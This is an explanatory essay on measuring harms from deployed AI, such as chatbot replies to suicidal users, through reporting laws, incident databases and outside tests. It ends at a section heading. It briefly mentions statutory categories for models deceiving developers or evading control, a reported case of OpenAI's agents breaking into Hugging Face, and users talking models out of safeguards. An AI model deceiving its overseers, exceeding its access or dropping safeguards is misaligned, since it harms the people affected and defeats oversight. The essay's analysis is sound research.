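# Monitoring the harms of deployed AI systems without a right to inspect them

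## What outsiders need to know and what companies must tell them

Monitoring deployed AI systems means finding out how often products such as chatbots, hiring software and image generators hurt people. The companies that run these products have the most direct evidence, in records such as conversation logs, user counts, complaints and internal studies. Regulators and researchers can rarely demand those records, so they rely on news reports, product tests, studies of users, figures that companies choose to publish, testimony from employees, and documents that courts and investigators obtain.

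AI systems still need monitoring after release, even if they were tested beforehand. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that pre-release tests cannot fully predict later effects, because harm depends on how people use a system and which other tools it runs with.

### One question and the facts behind it

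Working out how often chatbots respond badly to users who are thinking about suicide requires four facts, and no one party has all of them.

Measuring harm requires counting both bad replies and injuries or deaths. The company can search its logs for bad replies, such as messages that encourage the user or describe a method. An injury or death happens after the conversation, and the company usually never learns of it. A hospital, a coroner or the family learns of it, but often without seeing the conversation. Someone has to join the two sets of records to see the whole case.

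Outsiders also need to know the exposure, which is how often people meet the situation in which the harm could occur. In this example, it is the number of conversations in which a user shows signs of suicidal thinking. Ten bad replies would be alarming among a thousand such conversations but would call for a different response among ten million. Only whoever runs the service can count the conversations, and more than one company may be involved in running it. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and sells the application, so it receives all the usage data. Duolingo, the language-learning company, built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. In such arrangements, according to Stein and colleagues, the application maker receives the usage data, and the model's host also processes it but is expected to keep it confidential. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, fixed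 in training, that determine its outputs), people can run the model on their own machines, and there may be no central record to request.

Nobody has a record of the third fact, which is what would have happened without the system. Some people who discuss suicide with a chatbot would have harmed themselves anyway, and others may be alive because of a conversation. Finding out requires comparing similar people with and without the product, or with two versions of it. The company is best placed to do this because it can release a change to some users before others and compare the results.

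Finally, outsiders need to know what the company knew. Internal test results, complaints and warnings from staff are more useful for judging whether the company is to blame than for estimating how often harm occurs. The company holds these records, and they become public mostly when an employee discloses them or a court orders the company to produce them.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

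Most public discussion of AI harm starts from counts of incidents. An incident is a recorded event in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A simple identity shows what goes into such a count:

R = E × h × p

R is the number of reports recorded in some period, and E is exposure. The harm rate, h, is the share of exposures that end in harm. The reporting probability, p, is the chance that a harm appears somewhere outsiders can see it, such as a newspaper or a public database.

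| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures (E) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harm rate (h) | 1 per million | 0.5 per million | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occur (E × h) | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability (p) | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Recorded reports (R) | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Reports have tripled, the number of people harmed has risen by half to 150, and the risk per use has fallen by half to 0.5 per million. A health department planning its services needs the number of people harmed, while a parent deciding whether a child may use the product needs the risk per use. Outsiders can observe only the rise in reports, which isn't directly useful to either.

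Inferring the danger from the number of reports is harder. An outsider who sees reports go from 10 to 30 knows only that the changes in exposure (E), danger per use (h) and reporting (p) multiply to three. If reporting stayed flat, the system could have become three times as dangerous with no change in exposure, or exposure could have tripled with no change in the danger per use. Learning E from the company helps, but it yields only the number of reports per exposure, R/E, which also rises when journalists start paying attention, so outsiders need p as well to work out h.

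The number of harms is as uncertain as the trend. If p, the share of harms that get reported, lies anywhere between 1% and 50%, then 30 reports imply between 60 and 3,000 harms. Other industries have narrowed this range a great deal. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. At that rate, 30 reports imply about 33 collisions. Coverage is this high because the reporting systems overlap. At least ten others supplement the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. AI has no such network of reporting systems. Wei and Heim note that its independent databases lack backing from industry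 and government, and that most of the top contributors to the best-known one come from civil society.

The identity assumes that every report is true and counted only once. If the file contains false or duplicate reports, R can exceed the number of real harms. Also, h covers every exposure that ends in harm, including harms that would have happened without the system. Let h₀ be the rate at which the same people would have come to harm without the system. The harm due to the system is then E × (h − h₀). In the later year of the example, 150 harms occur. If h₀ were 0.3 per million, 90 of them would have happened anyway and the system added 60. If h₀ were 0.7 per million, 210 harms would have happened without the system, so it prevented 60. The incident count is the same in both cases, so even perfect reporting could not distinguish them.

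### What the law requires as of December 2026

Legislators can give outsiders three different powers. A duty to report obliges a company to notify an authority when a defined event occurs. A right to audit lets an independent party check whether the company does what it claims. A right to data lets someone demand records such as logs and user counts, even if nothing has gone wrong. In the identity, a reporting duty raises p for the events it covers but leaves E unknown. Only a right to data reveals E, and an audit can test whether the reports are complete.

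By Wei and Heim's count, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three American states have since passed their own. The table lists the European and American requirements.

| Law | Applies | Who reports | What | To whom, how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable) | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office, without undue delay |
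| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office, within 15 days at most |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
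| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, 72 hours |

The American laws share a template. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, so these laws don't require it to report anything.

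The event that triggers a report is a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe that all three states define the term identically. It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
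2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk has a separate definition, which requires a single incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

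The suicidal user's death does not clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody stole any weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and one death is far short of 50. The statutes leave "loss of control" undefined, so a lawyer could try the third category, but that phrase is hard to apply to a chatbot answering messages as it normally does. Even a thousand deaths after a thousand separate conversations would not meet the 50-death threshold on the ordinary reading of "single incident".

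The definition also excludes much of what people usually mean by AI harm. Wei and Heim's examples of damage from general-purpose AI include a $25.6 million fraud, explicit deepfakes and the accidental deletion of a company's code. The fraud is about a fortieth of the property threshold. Hiring software that screens out applicants because of their names causes neither bodily injury nor property damage. The definition is narrow even for the dangers its drafters had in mind. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require harm to have happened already, and conclude that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the July 2026 episode in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

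An incident report can be brief. California's mechanism calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes. The agency must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

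The public does not see these filings. AGORA's text exempts them from California's public-records law, though state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. The emergency office must produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information beginning on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar exemption, and its yearly reports start in 2028. These summaries will give a value of R for an extremely rare class of event, without an exposure figure or company names.

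*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds no independent mechanism for verifying companies' reporting in either the California or the New York law. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, but only after learning that something went unreported. Earlier drafts of the New York law provided for an outside audit, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

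Illinois requires independent safety audits of large AI developers under SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate such audits. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A summary of the act by the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the law and with its own framework, which concerns catastrophic risk, so the audit doesn't require anyone to count bad replies to suicidal users.

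### Europe's wider net

European law defines reportable incidents more broadly. DATUREX's *Art. 73 AI Act*, a German consultancy's annotated copy of the text, lists death (a single one can be enough), damage to health or property, infringements of fundamental rights and disruption of critical infrastructure as serious incidents.

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale according to a written plan. Article 73, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the provider makes the first judgment about cause, a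 company that sees only part of the evidence may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the core rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Under an amended transitional clause, the Act will also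 apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with exceptions for prohibited practices and for systems meant for public authorities. Articles 72 and 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before December 2027.

A general chatbot is not on the high-risk list in any case. For the suicide question, the relevant provision is Article 55, which covers the underlying model. It is part of Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the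 EU AI Act* explains that the Commission does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This is the one duty in the table under which a single death linked to a chatbot could plausibly lead to a mandatory report today.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office something close to a right to inspect. The office alone now supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as with ChatGPT, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The EU text allows AI Office officials to enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff, order a company to provide access to a system and explain how it works, and require it to preserve records. The office may also appoint outside auditors. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation. A company that resists a binding order risks periodic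 payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The office may use what it collects under these powers only to enforce the Act. It has no general mandate to publish harm rates, although it must publish its decisions on violations. Neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws gives university researchers, journalists or bereaved parents a right to usage data.

### Why companies decline to open their records

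The usual grounds for refusal are user privacy, trade secrets and security. Stein and colleagues discuss all three as obstacles a government would face. The American statutes already accommodate much of this by letting developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

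Privacy is a serious objection to handing over raw logs. Few records are as sensitive as a conversation about suicide, and many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought a researcher might read what they wrote. Stein and colleagues propose asking users to donate their own data, or analyzing logs with techniques that hide identities. They add that model hosts may already process usage data anonymously for safety and commercial purposes. Privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing totals. E, the number of conversations that showed signs of suicidal thinking in a given month, identifies nobody as long as the groups behind the figure are large enough.

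Trade secrecy does apply to E, because a breakdown of what people use a chatbot for, with therapy as one of the categories, could show competitors where there is unmet demand. The standard answer is confidential disclosure to a public body. There is precedent for this in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues argue, more contentiously, that some public disclosure may be good for competition. They also warn that conflicts of interest between commerce and public safety have emerged where governments promised complete confidentiality in monitoring products after sale.

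The security concern is that detailed accounts of failures teach people how to cause them. A transcript showing exactly how a user talked a model out of its safeguards on self-harm is useful to a safety engineer, but also to the next user who wants the same result. Coordinated sharing, which gives a small group the details and the public a description, addresses most of this concern. The concern hardly applies to publishing rates and totals.

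Companies also have an incentive not to look for harm, and this may be the hardest problem to solve. If a company searches its logs for bad replies, critics and plaintiffs can use the resulting count against it. Arnold and Llerena see this problem in voluntary disclosure, which brings more scrutiny to the firms that cooperate, and in duties that apply only when a company has chosen to run an assessment. They would set minimum requirements for assessments and let companies submit anonymized, aggregated reports. Wei and Heim draw a related point from the safety literature, that reporting systems meant for learning and those meant for assigning blame need opposite designs, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation deals with this partly by running at least eight separate voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. In AI, though, pooled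 reports without company names could show a regulator that chatbots in general are failing suicidal users, but those users would have no way to tell which chatbot to avoid.

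## Counting incidents from news reports

A journalist, a lawyer or a victim's family can publicly describe a harm even when the company reports nothing. Three databases collect these accounts, and most published figures on AI incidents come from them.

### How the databases collect entries

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators archive accidents so the whole industry can learn from them. Anyone can submit a news article through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms.

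*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, with 4,743 reports attached. A few people do much of the collecting. Most submitters had sent in one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents. By the end of July 2026 the newest was Incident 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), though this ID number is not an exact total.

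*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. A news-intelligence platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events. A third model writes the summaries and checks whether the monitor already lists similar events. The OECD does not verify the articles and expects to capture only some incidents.

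In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times as many as AIID. Much of the gap comes from the monitor's broader criteria for inclusion. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, more than a third of its entries were hazards. The entries for 10 November 2026 include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center components, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Each of these entries adds as much to the total as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, which is a very different kind of event.

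The third database is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Like AIID, it takes public submissions, which editors review. Richards and colleagues put its size at hundreds of incidents in 2025. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which excludes the many harms that develop gradually.

The best-known yearly figures come from the Stanford AI Index, an annual report that takes its counts from AIID. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series, notes that AIID keeps revising the totals for past years. Between May and July 2026, for example, AIID's editors added a suicide in Montreal that they dated to July 2025,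 an earthquake-warning failure from February 2023 and a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

The pace of additions also depends on the editors. They added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton's previous roundup. Judging by the ID numbers, they added 109 in the next three months. They added 148 from May to July. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election, then searched the local press and worked backward in time. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

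### How a harm reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. A hypothetical case can illustrate how they work. A woman in Porto talks to a chatbot in Portuguese for months about wanting to die. Its replies come to agree with her, and one night she injures herself and survives.

1. Someone has to notice the harm. A hospital treats her, so her injury passes. The months of worsening despair before it might not have.
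2. Someone has to connect the harm to an AI system. Her doctor doesn't ask about chatbots, and she may think of hers as the only one who listened.
3. A record has to survive. She may have deleted the app, and the conversation with it.
4. The record has to reach someone who will report it. Few people want to read about their own suicide attempt in a newspaper.
5. A database has to pick up the report. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to come across, and a regional Portuguese paper may have no such reader.
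6. The report has to fit the database's definition. If the paper mentions her in a general feature on loneliness and chatbots, editors looking for discrete incidents may leave it out.

The reporting probability p is the product of the chances of passing each filter. If her case had a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters, its p would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. A teenager's death in California that leads to a lawsuit might have a 90% chance at each, which gives a p of 53%. These percentages are invented, but they show how modest differences multiply. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, a database would hold about 34 cases like the Californian one for every case like hers.

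Slow harms are the least likely to be counted. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that a harm which builds up over months or years has no single event for a journalist to report. A user who gradually stops seeing friends because a companion app is easier company will probably never appear in any of the three databases. Private harms go unreported because the people involved keep quiet. Li and colleagues give the example of unsanctioned AI use at work or university, which people hide even where it is common. They suspect that the databases over-represent sensational and easily understood events such as deepfake impersonations.

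Some victims cannot report the harm because they don't know an AI system was involved. A job applicant rejected by software may get the same email as one rejected by a recruiter. AIID's Incident 1575 concerns allegations that the company Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. AIID dates the incident to January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that applicants filed a class action in California that month, so any scoring must have happened earlier. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case that is even less likely to be recorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people in certain postcodes. No one has the money to sue, no reporter writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

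Companies could fill some of these gaps but rarely do. AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute records, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened as planned. McGregor attributes companies' silence to the same fear of lawsuits that discourages them from searching their logs, and advises them to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer without adding anything to the public record.

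### What studies of the databases have found

Li and colleagues studied 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. Most of the incidents harmed someone other than the user, such as the subject of a fake nude image, and malicious use played a part in 198 of them. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI in general had found that the person harmed was nearly always the user. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that generative AI does harm in a different way. They may be right, but deepfakes account for much of the malicious use, and they suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes. The databases alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the technology and how much from news coverage.

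Coding choices also affect the results. When a report did not say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded it as though the decision had been wrong.

The largest study of this kind, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), covers 1,331 incidents that harmed a minor or plausibly could have. The researchers assigned each incident a main cause and, where the reports allowed it, a main type of harm to the child. Harms to dignity and identity were the most common (475 incidents), followed by psychological harms (409). Sexualization and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The researchers attributed 779 incidents to the way people and institutions deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and only 196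 to a technical failure of the model. They conclude that testing models before release cannot by itself anticipate the harms that children most often suffer in the reported cases.

The figures on causes are weaker evidence than those on harms. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on the cause scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80. Agreement on the type of harm was only a little better, at 0.73. The study didn't record which company made or ran each system, so readers can't use it to check how the systems had scored on safety benchmarks. The data therefore don't test the title's claim that the systems were "safe by benchmark", which is an argument about what benchmarks measure.

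Jiao and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They relied mostly on English-language reporting and did not record where incidents took place. They expect their counts to understate dependency and other slow harms. The material includes no child's own account, because every incident came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. They use "prevalence" to mean frequency among reported incidents, rather than its usual meaning of how common a harm is in a population.

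Jiao and colleagues removed the duplicates they found, but they also warn that the databases may list related events separately. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The monitor attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death, or a feature on its anniversary, is likely to become a new entry. A search of the monitor by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how many duplicates there can be. They looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

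The problem with AIID was instead overcounting. The same question returned two entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The language model that read the entries estimated that they represented two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all of the increase. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm, which is reasonable once someone has read the entries, but counts from raw search results can be far too high.

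### Dividing by use: chatbots and self-harm

Even an accurate count of incidents would leave out exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate from public figures. They asked in how many conversations a year American users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. The calculation has four steps.

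The first step was to estimate the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. It drew between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI sites, so scaling up to include the other products gives about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

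Second, Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure using OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to every month and every company's product, which implies about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

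Third, they needed the share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's grading of its own models. They assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model and then updated the new one.

Fourth, they multiplied. The result is about 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

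Bad responses therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. The rate fell from 60% to 33%, about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 matches 1.7/3, allowing for rounding.) Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous. The harm rate h in this case is based on bad replies and doesn't directly measure how many users went on to hurt themselves.

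The fall in the rate from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own products. The third step assumed the 60%, so 2.4 million is 60% of 4 million by construction. The 33% is an average of the three assumed shares, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. User numbers affect the rate only through those weights. If 60% of responses had still been bad throughout 2025, there would have been 7.2 million bad responses that year.

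| Assumption about 2025 | Share of bad responses | Bad responses in 2025 | Rate compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots improved as OpenAI's grades suggest | 33% | 4.0 million | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT improved, but other products, with a third of conversations, did not | 42% | 5.1 million | 0.70 |
| No chatbot improved | 60% | 7.2 million | 1.00 |

The middle row is an illustration, but the same question applies to real services. Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. Character.AI and similar services, where users talk to invented personalities, are smaller but popular with teenagers, who were involved in most of the highly publicized deaths.

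There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI's grades come from conversations it chose as "challenging". If models do better in ordinary conversations, the true number of bad responses is well below 4 million. There are no grades for models before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the figure for early 2024 is a guess. Models also tend to get worse over long conversations, and several of the users who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

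Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by roughly a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The result was 58.6% "mitigating", 9.8% "escalating" (more exposure and more danger per exposure), and 31.6% too close to call. This is weak support for an improvement, and the simulation treats the four estimates as independent although they share most of their inputs. The evidence for growth in exposure is stronger because it comes mainly from user numbers, but it still depends on the 0.15% share having stayed the same for two years.

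Trout and colleagues made a broader attempt to divide incidents by use. Their report, led by a company that works on insurance for AI, compares an index of incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. The incident index roughly doubled each year while the usage index grew about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% over the period. When they dropped one or two data sources at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations.

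Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use. But their ratio is R/E, so a drop in reporting could produce the same fall. They acknowledge this problem and note that media attention may push AIID's count up, but they suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs it, as AI failures become routine and stop making the news. The editors' capacity may also limit the count. If a small group reads and files every report, AIID cannot grow 19-fold in two years, as the usage index did, however many harms occur.

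### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Epidemiologists and wildlife biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from their lists. It needs two lists of the same kind of event and a count of the events that appear on both. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but do not apply it to the incident databases.

Suppose database A holds 100 incidents, database B holds 80, and 40 appear in both. Half of B's entries are also in A. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, then A must hold about half of all incidents, and there must be 200. In general, with n1 and n2 entries on the two lists and m in common, the estimated total is

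N = n1 × n2 / m

Here the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 incidents. The two lists together contain 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different incidents, so 60 are on neither. The method also gives each list's reporting probability, 50% for A and 40% for B.

This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues judge that AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same news coverage, so the AI databases fail this condition. Suppose that 500 incidents occurred, newspapers covered 200 of them, and both databases choose only from newspapers. A picks 100 of the 200 and B picks 80. Even if both choose at random, about 40 will overlap and the formula will again give 200, which is only the number of incidents in the news. The other 300, including the case of the woman in Porto, had no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate leaves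 them out.

Incidents in the news also don't all have the same chance of entering a database. A death that leads to a lawsuit against a famous company gets dozens of articles and will probably end up in both databases, while an incident covered only by a short item in a local paper may end up in neither. This raises the overlap and lowers the estimate further, making the databases appear more complete. With 60 shared entries instead of 40, the formula gives 133 incidents, of which only 13 are missing from both lists. Careless matching has the opposite effect. If A and B list the same event under different titles and it isn't recognized as a match, m is too small and the estimate too large.

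The self-harm cases show that the current databases could support only a very rough estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in AIID and three in the OECD's monitor, but did not report how many appeared in both. If all three of the OECD's cases were also in AIID, the formula would give a total of six, all of them already in AIID. With two in common it would give nine, and with one, 18. Each match fewer would raise the estimate by at least half, and all three estimates would cover only cases that had a chance of making the news.

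A better second list could include cases that no journalist had reported. Coroners' files could serve as that list for deaths if investigators routinely checked whether the person had been talking to a chatbot.

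## Testing the product from outside

An incident database records a harm only if somebody notices it and writes about it. An outside test, or black-box audit, avoids this under-reporting because the researcher sees every reply to the test messages. The researcher sends the messages to a chatbot, sometimes posing as a teenager through a test account, and scores the replies. The result is a failure rate, the share of test messages that get a bad reply. No real user takes part, so the test can't show how often a bad reply leads to an injury.

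### How a test works

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide. In earlier work, 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had rated the danger of answering each question on a five-level scale. They gave questions about national statistics the lowest rating and questions about the lethality of an attempt the highest.

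A script logged in to each chatbot's public website and typed the questions as a user would. Other scripts sent the same questions through the developer interface (API), which companies use to build products on someone else's model. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each question 100 times by each route and collected 30,000 replies.

A language model then sorted the replies into direct answers and everything else, such as refusals and referrals to a crisis line. As a check, human raters classified 300 of the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and the model's labels matched theirs on 289.

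Most tests end with a comparison, in which the tester changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Cantor and colleagues compared the website with the developer interface. Other testers vary the date, the user's apparent age or, for hiring software, the name on an otherwise identical application.

Some failures appear only in longer conversations. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, which the team expanded into 983 versions. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers continued the conversation twice from that point, once with the teenager agreeing and once with the teenager declining. The two conversations were identical until then, so a consistent difference afterward comes from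 the teenager's response.

Scoring is harder when it calls for clinical judgment. Mock and colleagues used a language model to judge each conversation against 22 criteria. The model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, about as weak as the agreement on causes in the study of incidents involving children.

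The choice of criterion can also change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

### What recent tests have found

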